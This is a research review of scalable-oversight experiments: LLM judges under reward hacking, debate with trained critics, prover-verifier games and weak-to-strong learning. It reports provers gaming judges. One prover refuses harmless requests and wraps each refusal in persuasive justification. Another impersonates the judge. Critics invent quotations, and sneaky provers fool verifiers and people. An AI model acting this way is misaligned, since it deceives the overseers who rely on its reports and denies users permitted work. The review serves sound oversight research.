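Across all 12 cells, judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus. The Spearman correlation between AUC and plateau, which compares rankings, was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between gap and plateau was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Onset had a correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals included zero.

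These figures favour the judge account, but not decisively. The difference between the two plateau correlations is −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. For a given prover, Wang's gap is the logit of AUC minus a constant, so the gap and AUC rank that prover's judges in the same order. Only comparisons between provers can distinguish the accounts, and there were just two provers, so more judges would not have helped much.

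The models were also small, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning. Most importantly, only one judge had fewer parameters than its prover, and it solved GSM8K about as well as the prover did. It resisted the prover for about as long as the 1.5B Qwen judge did. This result is no evidence of an effect from the capability gap, but the experiment didn't test a prover much more capable than its judge, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

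Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, provide some evidence for the gap account. They trained provers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories that a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge would prefer, and measured quality with a 32-billion-parameter reference model trained on Reddit votes. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, quality peaked around step 130 for the largest prover, around step 320 for the second largest, and at about step 460, near the end of training, for the two smallest. But the largest prover also reached the highest peak, and quality showed no such early decline when the judge answered without reasoning. They ran each setting only once.

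A better judge clearly helps, but it is still uncertain whether the capability gap has an effect of its own. Wang's results are a good reason not to assume that a judge is safe because it is far more capable than its prover, but they don't justify ignoring provers that become far more capable than their judges.

### Larger judges

Within each of Wang's three main families, larger judges had lower plateaus. Plateaus also differed between families, ranging from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Weak judges also made the 0.5B prover less accurate. By step 150, its accuracy had fallen from 33% to 9% under the smallest Qwen judge and to 2% under the smallest OLMo judge, but it was still 33% under the 7B Qwen judge.

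Accuracy barely rose under any judge, but when Wang repeated the training and rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5B prover improved by 5.4 points. The 0.5B prover gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may not be why it failed to improve in the earlier runs.

Larger judges had a similar effect in open-ended tasks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores that a reference model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers to general requests. It then trained three different provers against these judges. Under every judge that scored answers without reasoning, the provers eventually received nearly perfect scores from the judge while their scores from the reference model kept falling. Larger judges delayed this decline and usually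 led to a higher peak in the reference model's scores.

A larger judge from outside the training loop also offers limited protection. Zhou gave Qwen3-14B wrong answers from the 4-billion-parameter model, and it accepted 57% of those written before training and 77% of those written after. When a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to agree, the share of wrong answers accepted still rose, from 44% to 65% on average. Wang found that mistakes carried over less well between judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it only partly.

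A larger judge therefore delays hacking and makes it less severe, but no judge that Wang trained against was large enough to prevent it, and neither was any non-reasoning judge in Liu and colleagues' study. A larger judge can still be worth using. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the best non-reasoning judge for a 4-billion-parameter prover was the largest they tried, with 14 billion parameters.

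### Judges that reason

Liu and colleagues also trained judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters to reason before scoring, by imitating the reference model's written reasoning. This seemed at first to solve the problem, because the scores the reference model gave the provers kept rising throughout training, and rose much faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from a prover based on Llama-3.1-8B. It had learned to refuse harmless requests and to surround each refusal with text arguing that it was the right response, and every output they read followed this strategy. The strategy still fooled the reference model after they rewrote its instructions to warn against it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative-writing questions, this small prover beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about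 90% of the time.

With reasoning, the prover found a strategy that fooled the reference as well as its own judge, instead of exploiting errors that only its own judge made. This is arguably worse for an experimenter, because the score meant to expose hacking now rises when the prover hacks. It is also a reason for caution about every study that uses a model's score as a substitute for the truth, including those of Gao and Raychev and their colleagues. Wang and Zhou avoid this because their maths problems have known answers.

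A judge's agreement with the reference did not predict which kind of hacking would occur. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4B judge with reasoning scored 85.9, but of the two, only the 14B judge's provers showed the usual decline. Provers also declined when trained against another 4B reasoning judge, which scored 85.1 and had learned by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the reference's reasoning. Judges that reasoned for about 1,000 tokens led to higher reference scores than those that reasoned for 43 or 200.

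Raychev and colleagues seem to contradict this. Their reasoning judges were also more accurate on a fixed test, but led to worse stories than judges without reasoning in seven of eight comparisons. The training methods may explain much of the disagreement. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their reference model also gave verdicts without reasoning, whereas Liu and colleagues' reference reasoned at length. In both studies, the judges that came out best worked most like the reference, and they may have done so only because they shared more of its errors. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the stories, it preferred those produced by training with non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

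Kenton and colleagues had an answer key. In their baseline, where the prover had no opponent, it learned to hack the judge even though the judge reasoned. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of the prover's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Showing the judge two solutions side by side made hacking faster.

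### Judges that solve the problem first

How a judge uses its reasoning may matter more than how much it reasons. Zhou told a judge to recompute the answer before giving its verdict, and it still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the model's solution throughout. Zhou also trained a model against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's solution and accepted only matching answers. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

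The reason is simple. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If its mistakes are independent of the prover's, and $s$ is its own accuracy on the problems the prover gets wrong, then

$$f\le 1-s.$$

In Zhou's experiment, the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the prover solved 20% with its reasoning suppressed. The remedy was therefore tested with about the most favourable capability gap possible. When Zhou instead used judges to select among 16 programs for each coding problem, the remedy reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overrating from 38 points to 23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, overrating rose from 59 points to 64.

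The bound gives little protection once the prover is much more capable than the judge, because $s$ is then likely to be low on the problems the prover still gets wrong. The judge would also reject correct answers that it could not find itself. Because the method needs answers that can be matched exactly, it can't be used for most open-ended work.

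## Training debaters against a weaker judge

Adding an opponent should reduce the reward a model can expect from trying to fool the judge, because the opponent is trained to argue against the model's answer and earns reward when the judge rejects it. But the opponent can also exploit the judge's errors, so the judge may do no better with two trained models than with one.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win can make their judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, each defending an assigned answer to a QuALITY question about a story that only the debaters could read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the rest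 of the debate from each one, then used a variant of DPO to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that debater's answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

Self-play raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on debates between two fully trained copies than on debates between two copies without self-play. A consultant trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, which probably helped the judge. Debaters' win rates under the training judge closely matched those under an untrained GPT-4o judge. The match was much weaker for consultants, so they had probably learned to exploit quirks of the training judge.

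This judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable than the debaters, which were 8-billion-parameter Llama models. It was weaker only in that it could not read the story. The debaters were assigned their answers, so training could not make those answers more accurate. There was little sign that rebuttals mattered, since the judge did equally well when each side gave a single speech and could not reply.

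In an earlier attempt, reported in 2023, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2. The debaters became more convincing, but this had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as the judge itself trained on correct answers. A second judge that trained on the same questions without seeing the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge apparently learned to make better use of the debates.

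### One model as prover and critic

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on a task where the prover writes its own answer and the judge sees everything the prover knows. The task was competition mathematics, with problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both prover and critic, and a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. There were three variants:

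- Answer only: the judge reads the problem and the prover's solution.
- Critique: the critic responds to the solution, and the judge reads both.
- Rebuttal: the prover also replies to the critique before the judge decides.

In every variant, the judge decides whether the final answer in the original solution is correct. It gives eight separate verdicts. If six of them accept the answer, the prover earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both players reason privately before they write, and they lose reward if a critique or rebuttal exceeds the word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A comparison run rewards the prover for correct answers without using a judge.

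To train a turn, the researchers keep the earlier turns fixed, generate several versions of that turn and play each debate to the end. Training then reinforces the versions that earned the most reward. In the critique variant, about half of each batch trains the prover and half trains the critic.

After training, Kenton and colleagues would use only the prover's first answer and discard the critic and any rebuttals. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever its merits. The critic may even lie, as long as its attacks push the prover towards correct answers.

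The prover started out slightly less accurate than its judge but soon overtook it. At its peak in debate, it solved 74.7% of the validation problems, 8 percentage points more than the judge. The experiment therefore doesn't test a prover that starts far ahead of its judge.

### Tracking a judge under pressure from both sides

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The researchers counted a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

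As before, $p$ is prover accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts. If $a=pt+(1-p)f$ is the overall acceptance rate, then

$$\text{MCC}=(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}.$$

The first factor is the judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The table gives invented figures for a prover that is right 70% of the time.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Prover's average reward | MCC |
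|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 30% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Prover exploits the judge | 95% | 80% | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 40% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The prover's reward rises in one case and falls in the other, but the MCC falls in both, so a falling MCC can indicate hacking by either player.

### A steadier judge and a slightly better prover

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the prover's reward kept rising, and the prover's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer. The prover's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

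Debate raised the prover's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, recovering 45% of the performance gap. That percentage is quite uncertain because the ceiling of 77.3% comes from a single run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of that run's 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap.

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. If the effective sample size were a quarter of the nominal one, for example, the probability would be about 93%.

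Avoiding the later decline is more useful to a developer than gaining the two extra points. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and a developer who has one doesn't need the judge. A developer without an answer key will probably train past the peak, where accuracy drops only slightly with a critic but a lot without one.

However, slower training could explain some of the delay in hacking. For stability, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without a critic, and only half of each batch trained the prover. The three runs without a critic differed in their random seed, so they don't show whether a prover trained more slowly without a critic would also have taken longer to hack the judge. The higher peak is somewhat better evidence for debate, although a lower learning rate can also raise a peak.

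Both players learned, unlike the provers in Guan and Hou's experiment, which hardly changed. Kenton and colleagues matched players from different stages of training, because win rates between equally trained players may stay flat while both sides improve. Later provers won more often than earlier ones against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved against a given prover until about 25%.

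In one late debate, the critic correctly identified an error in the prover's solution. The problem asked for the smallest possible product of two expressions that add up to 8. The prover's method needed a cubic equation to have three positive roots, but the prover checked only the weaker condition that the equation's derivative had real roots. Its answer was about 15.86, while the true minimum is $22\sqrt{11}-57\approx15.97$. In under 100 words, the critic pointed out that the cubic has only one real root at the supposed minimum, so the answer was unattainable, and the judge rejected it.

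### Longer debates for weaker judges

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with the weakened judge, which gave short verdicts without written reasoning. The prover hacked this judge faster, and a critique alone protected it much less than the normal judge. The MCC held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. Prover accuracy followed the same order.

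With a rebuttal, the prover's accuracy under the weakened judge came close to its accuracy under the normal judge with a critique alone. The rebuttal made no difference in preliminary runs with the normal judge. A judge that cannot work out the answer itself has to rely more on what the debaters write, so it makes sense that another turn would help it most.

Experiments without training had suggested that rebuttals matter little. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals hardly changed their judges' verdicts, though they left open whether rebuttals matter in training. Khan and colleagues found that longer debates made a weak judge less accurate. Rebuttals may become necessary once the critic is trained, since an untrained critic has had no chance to learn which false objections persuade the judge.

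The transcripts support this explanation, but they are not very reassuring. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the prover's solution and falsely claimed that the prover had misread the problem. The prover used capital letters in its rebuttals and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, and the prover's first answers improved.

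The MCC also fell about as fast under the weakened judge with a rebuttal as under the normal judge with a critique, but it started lower. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. The experiment covers only one extra turn and one way of weakening a judge, so it doesn't show how far longer debates could make up for a wider capability gap.

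### Keeping the critic under control

The main results depended on the word limits. In early runs without them, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report that the prover's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think hacking by the critic is the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

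The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the prover must prepare for any attack. A word limit reduces that advantage but may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the prover's accuracy remained stable. All four debate runs that Kenton and colleagues pooled had similar peaks, so the choice of limit between 50 and 150 words seems to have mattered little.

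Instructions influenced the critics' behavior much less than reward did. Most critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that changed the answer. Early in training they often conceded, but by the end they rarely did. Instead, they pointed out steps the prover had skipped, which sometimes helped the judge, and quibbled over the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of the judge's verdicts. Critics instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

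Training with reward also overrode instructions to deceive. When Kenton and colleagues told the prover to give wrong but convincing answers, its accuracy started much lower but eventually peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. It had learned that solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, because a goal from a prompt is probably easier to train away than one from earlier training. Debate also relies on both players trying to win, and players that already shared a hidden goal could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

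The researchers also tested whether the critic lacked the skill to help. They froze the prover and trained the critic on true answers. The critic learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct verdict. In the rough model used earlier for fixed debaters, training can raise the critic's own ability $c$, but the judge still limits $u$, the share of the critic's advantage that the judge can use. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

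Part of the difficulty is that the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with flawed reasoning can still end in the right number. So even when the critic identifies a real flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. That makes pointing to a single bad step less useful.

Another way to restrain a critic is to check its objections. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic picks a specific test that it predicts the answer will fail, and an external validator determines whether it does. The critic gets no reward for a false objection, however persuasive. This works well for code, where the validator can run the test, but open-ended research often has no such validator.

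### A better prover with a worse judge

In a smaller experiment posted on a forum in 2026, the critic gained an advantage over the prover. Copies of Qwen3-30B debated the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. In one version, the critic replied once to the prover's solution. In the other, the prover answered the critique and the critic gave the final reply.

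With the weak judge, the prover's accuracy rose more in both versions than it did without a critic, though less than it did with true answers as the reward. But in the longer version, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution. Sometimes it called the solution correct in its first turn, then denounced it in its last, when the prover could no longer reply.

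The same problem developed more slowly and was less severe when the judge was stronger, in this case another copy of Qwen3-30B. But that judge was almost always right at the start, so it had less need of a critic, and debate gave the prover no clear advantage over training without one.

A prover can improve even as its judge becomes less accurate. As in GRPO, training depends on how an answer's reward compares with the average for the same question. A correct answer earns $t-f$ more than a wrong one on average, where $t$ and $f$ are the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. In an invented example, 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The critic then becomes harsher, which lowers these rates to 50% and 20%. Judge accuracy drops from 80% to 56%, but the gap between the two rates is still 30 percentage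 points, so the prover's incentive to answer correctly is unchanged.

The MCC would also fall in this example, from 0.33 to 0.24. A falling MCC is therefore a warning sign, but it does not always mean that training has stopped rewarding correct answers. However, if a critic convinces the judge to reject everything, the prover has nothing to learn from.

The ranking of the methods is tentative because the forum results come from a single random seed and the team put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. The findings about the critic's behaviour are easier to trust because the researchers saw the same pattern with both judges and confirmed it by reading transcripts.

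### Selection as a stand-in for training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied each player's effect separately, without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then imitate training by selecting the solutions that the judge preferred.

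Their method, best-of-$n$, draws $n$ solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If a pool of $N$ solutions is ranked from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), the chance of selecting the solution with rank $r$ is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above $r$, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. In a pool of 50, the solution the judge rates highest has a 2% chance of being selected when $n=1$, 18% when $n=10$ and 33% when $n=20$. For the critic, selection favours critiques that leave the judge least confident in the solution.

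The tests used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in the Lean language), each of which Sonnet answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time. On the programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so selecting for a weak judge's approval is not always harmful.

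Adding a critic reduced the hacking on programming and Lean. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean. To test whether the extra text alone explained these gains, the researchers let the prover think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

Selecting the strongest critiques made no detectable difference. A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that without a critic, the judge gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. With three different critiques of each, the judge gives the wrong solution 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the correct one 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correct solution now scores higher on average, by 0.7 to 0.5. Using only the most damaging critique of each solution widens the margin, to 0.6 against 0.1, but doesn't change which solution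 wins.

The "unoptimised" critic in this method is also stronger than its name suggests, because each solution's score averages all its critiques. A follow-up analysis found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critiques mattered little except on programming questions with rebuttals. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the prover gets only one critique of each solution, which is a much noisier signal.

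Despite the null result overall, stronger selection of critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, mainly because the selected critics were better at finding inputs on which the program failed. One program was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a network. In a weak critique, the critic tried a network with a centre and two neighbours, calculated 6 steps and concluded that the program's output of 6 was correct. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a more persuasive critique, the critic said that the correct figure was 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

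The correct figure is 5. The walk reaches one neighbour in a single step. Each two-step attempt to reach the other then succeeds half the time, so the walk needs four more steps on average. The critique was right that the program fails on this input but wrong about the correct value. Persuading the judge improved the verdict, but the fact that it worked also shows that this judge didn't check the arithmetic.

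### Why the results differ

| | Gemini debaters | Qwen debaters | Best-of-$n$ selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | Slightly below 67% | High, unless reasoning is short | 5–60%, by choice of questions |
| Length of critiques | Up to 50–150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Last speaker | Critic, or prover in the rebuttal variant | Critic | Critic, or prover with a rebuttal |
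| Prover accuracy | Rises and stays high | Rises | Usually higher with more turns |
| Judge | Holds steady for longer | Rejects more correct answers | Less prone to hacking with a critic on two of three tasks |

Prover accuracy rose in both training experiments, so much of the disagreement between them is about the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B had already mastered most of MATH, and they think this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can win most debates only by misleading the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, at least a quarter of the solutions were wrong throughout, so the critic had more to gain from finding real errors.

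The difference in critique length probably matters as well. The Qwen critics could write several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues found that their critic dominated when they set no length limit. Their judge was also better than Llama 3.1 8B, and it could reason before deciding.

The advantage of speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' critique variant, where the normal judge still performed well. Speaking last was more damaging in the Qwen experiment, perhaps because the critic could use its first turn to gain the judge's trust.

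It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic must train alongside the prover. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that an untrained critic was enough. A plausible explanation is that a frozen critic and a frozen judge together form a better fixed judge, which a prover can still learn to exploit given enough training. Best-of-$n$ selection applies less optimization pressure because it can only choose among solutions the model already writes.

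Selection also works on one question at a time, whereas a prover in training can learn a trick that works on many. Kenton and colleagues found that a prover's success with the judge carried over to new problems more readily than the mathematical skill it gained from training on true answers. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, selection will underestimate how much a prover can gain by hacking a frozen critic and judge, and therefore how much it helps to keep training the critic.

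## Training with small verifiers and with weak teachers

A prover-verifier game trains the verifier as well as the prover, whereas most of the debate experiments kept the judge frozen while the prover and critic learned. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed such games for neural networks in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues adapted them to language models that write out their reasoning.

### Rounds of attack and repair

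All the models come from the GPT-4 family, and they solve school-level word problems. Each round trains a new verifier on solutions, half of them correct, from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds. A new prover, instructed to be either helpful or sneaky, then trains against this verifier on a separate set of problems. Only the solutions carry over to the next round.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier in this game commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds optimally, the equilibria are exactly the cases where completeness and soundness hold. But the proof assumes the prover can be any function, and it does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

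The results depended heavily on the prover's reward. In the version that worked best, the prover lost one point for any solution that scored below its batch's average, whether or not it was correct. For a solution above the average, the prover gained the margin above the average if the solution fit its role and lost that margin if it didn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which gave the prover the verifier's score only for solutions that fit the role. The helpful and sneaky solutions then diverged in style, and a tiny classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can exploit such a difference to reject sneaky solutions without finding any errors. With the better reward, the same kind of classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but no better than chance in the last.

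### Too small, too large

Kirchner and colleagues measure the verifier's size by its pretraining compute relative to the prover's.

| Verifier's compute relative to prover's | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and degenerate solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The verifier becomes harder to fool and the helpful prover improves |
| Equal | An accurate prover with illegible solutions, and a verifier that gets no harder to fool |

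These gaps in compute correspond to smaller gaps in parameter count. When developers scale training data along with model size, compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute would then have about a thirtieth of its parameters.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check solutions, while a prover the same size as its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Both ideas are plausible, but they tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier 1/1,000 the prover's size, so poor settings could also explain the failures at either end. They describe no verifier between 1/60 of the prover's size and equal size, so the upper limit on workable verifier size could lie anywhere in that range.

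Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack each verifier in three ways. After the initial round, none of the attacks broke the 1/100 verifier within 8,000 training steps, but two of the three still broke the 1/1,000 verifier until round 4. This agrees with Wang's finding that larger frozen judges take longer to hack.

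Soundness must hold against any prover, and testing three attacks falls far short of that. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover strategy from those that limit only average error. The three attacks provide neither guarantee, but they do show that the verifier is harder to fool after training.

### Do people benefit from a small verifier's training?

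When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to be correct, its solutions grew longer, began solving each problem in several ways, and eventually became unintelligible. People checking them became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably.

The game avoided this. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made almost 16,000 judgments. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and the prover was considerably more accurate than that model. Half the sampled solutions were correct, so the contractors could not score better just because the prover made fewer mistakes.

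However, all the wrong solutions in this study were honest mistakes. The evidence on deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot, in which people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. Only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the trend. But a real decline would make sense, because the verifier is retrained on the deceptive solutions from each round and people are not. The game may therefore produce a prover that deceives people better even as the verifier improves.

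### Separating the answer from the explanation

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover Kirchner and colleagues trained to be legible reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax.

Giving up some accuracy for legibility can be worthwhile. Suppose the accurate prover solves 80 of 100 problems correctly and the legible prover solves 60. If people accept 70% of the accurate prover's correct solutions and 50% of its wrong ones, they accept 56 correct solutions and 10 wrong ones. If they accept 90% of the legible prover's correct solutions and 20% of its wrong ones, they accept 54 correct solutions and 8 wrong ones. In this invented example, the accurate prover produces 20 more correct solutions, but people accept only two more.

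Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by giving the two jobs to different models. A *solver* trains only to find correct answers. A *translator* then rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the solver's final answer. A sneaky version of the translator is given the correct answer and writes a convincing case for a wrong one. The verifier trains on the output of both translators.

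The solver and translator were based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the verifier on Qwen2 with 1.5 billion. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The design nearly guarantees this, since a translator that copies the final answer cannot lose accuracy. There is little evidence that the translations are easy to check. Kim and Lee observed that they became shorter and better structured, but ran no study with people. The sneaky translator did need more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

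The 35-point tax in Kim and Lee's ordinary game probably overstates the problem. They acknowledge that another main cause could be that the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

A "faithful" translator is also faithful only to the solver, which was wrong 43% of the time. Training still favours the more convincing translations of wrong answers, and the verifier has to catch them. The reward seems meant to prevent this, because it turns a high verifier score into a penalty when the solver is wrong. But with four translations per group, the penalty for an above-average score can never exceed about 1.7 points, while the penalty for a below-average score is always 2.

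### Verifiers that ask questions

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares protocols in which the verifier only reads what the prover wrote, like those above, with protocols in which it can ask questions. In theory, a verifier that reads a single message can settle problems in NP, and one that questions a prover over many turns can settle problems in PSPACE, the same class as debate. A verifier that questions two provers that cannot communicate with each other can settle problems in NEXP, which includes problems whose written proofs would be exponentially long.

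Hammond and Adam-Day first trained small networks to decide whether two graphs of about ten points have the same structure. The verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. The networks learned the task well only under the protocol in which the verifier questions a single prover. The version with two provers is more powerful in theory but was harder to learn. Questioning helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to learn from the exchange.

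Hammond and Adam-Day then had GPT-4o-mini check Python programs for subtle bugs, with GPT-4o as the prover. Every protocol improved on a verifier trained alone, and the two with questioning did best, with gains of around 11%. Much of this improvement may be due to a weak baseline. The training used only conversations that ended in a correct verdict, which made the lone verifier reject too many programs. When they corrected this, its average accuracy rose a great deal, while the protocols' averages changed little. The correction also reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong on all ten attempts, most notably in debate.

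A verifier can't make up for missing knowledge by questioning the prover. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had a frozen model question a prover over several rounds. The model's verdicts were useful on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions but fell almost to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, where it lacked the knowledge to challenge the prover. Kirchner and colleagues used school arithmetic, which is about the easiest possible test for a small verifier, so the size ratios that worked for them may not work in harder subjects.

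### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation relies on the weaker party only for training labels, and nobody checks the strong model's answers afterwards. Burns and colleagues first trained the weak model, the teacher, on true labels so that it could label new examples for the strong model, the student. The student could learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. The hope is that it has already learned the task in pretraining and that imperfect labels are enough to indicate which task to do.

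The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the share of the performance gap they recovered varied a lot by task:

| Task | Performance gap recovered | Trend as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even for very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
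| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% for small gaps | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

The last task, reward modelling, is closest to what overseers actually do, and it had the least encouraging results.

The share recovered can be misleading when the student grows, because the ceiling rises too. If the teacher scores $W$, the ceiling is $C$ and the student recovers a share $r$ of the gap, then the student falls short of its potential by

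$$(1-r)(C-W).$$

A larger student can recover a larger share of the gap between its teacher's score and its own ceiling, yet leave more of its ability unused. Suppose a teacher scores 60%. A medium student with a ceiling of 80% recovers 40% of the gap and scores 68%, 12 points below its ceiling. A large student with a ceiling of 95% recovers 60% of the gap and scores 81%, 14 points below its ceiling.

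Burns and colleagues improved the language results with a *confidence loss*, which mixes the teacher's label with the student's current answer. Suppose the teacher puts 70% on "yes", the student leans towards "no", and the two are weighted equally. The student's lean is treated as a full "no", so the training target becomes 35% "yes", which favours the student's answer. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this method raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, whose own answers were presumably less reliable.

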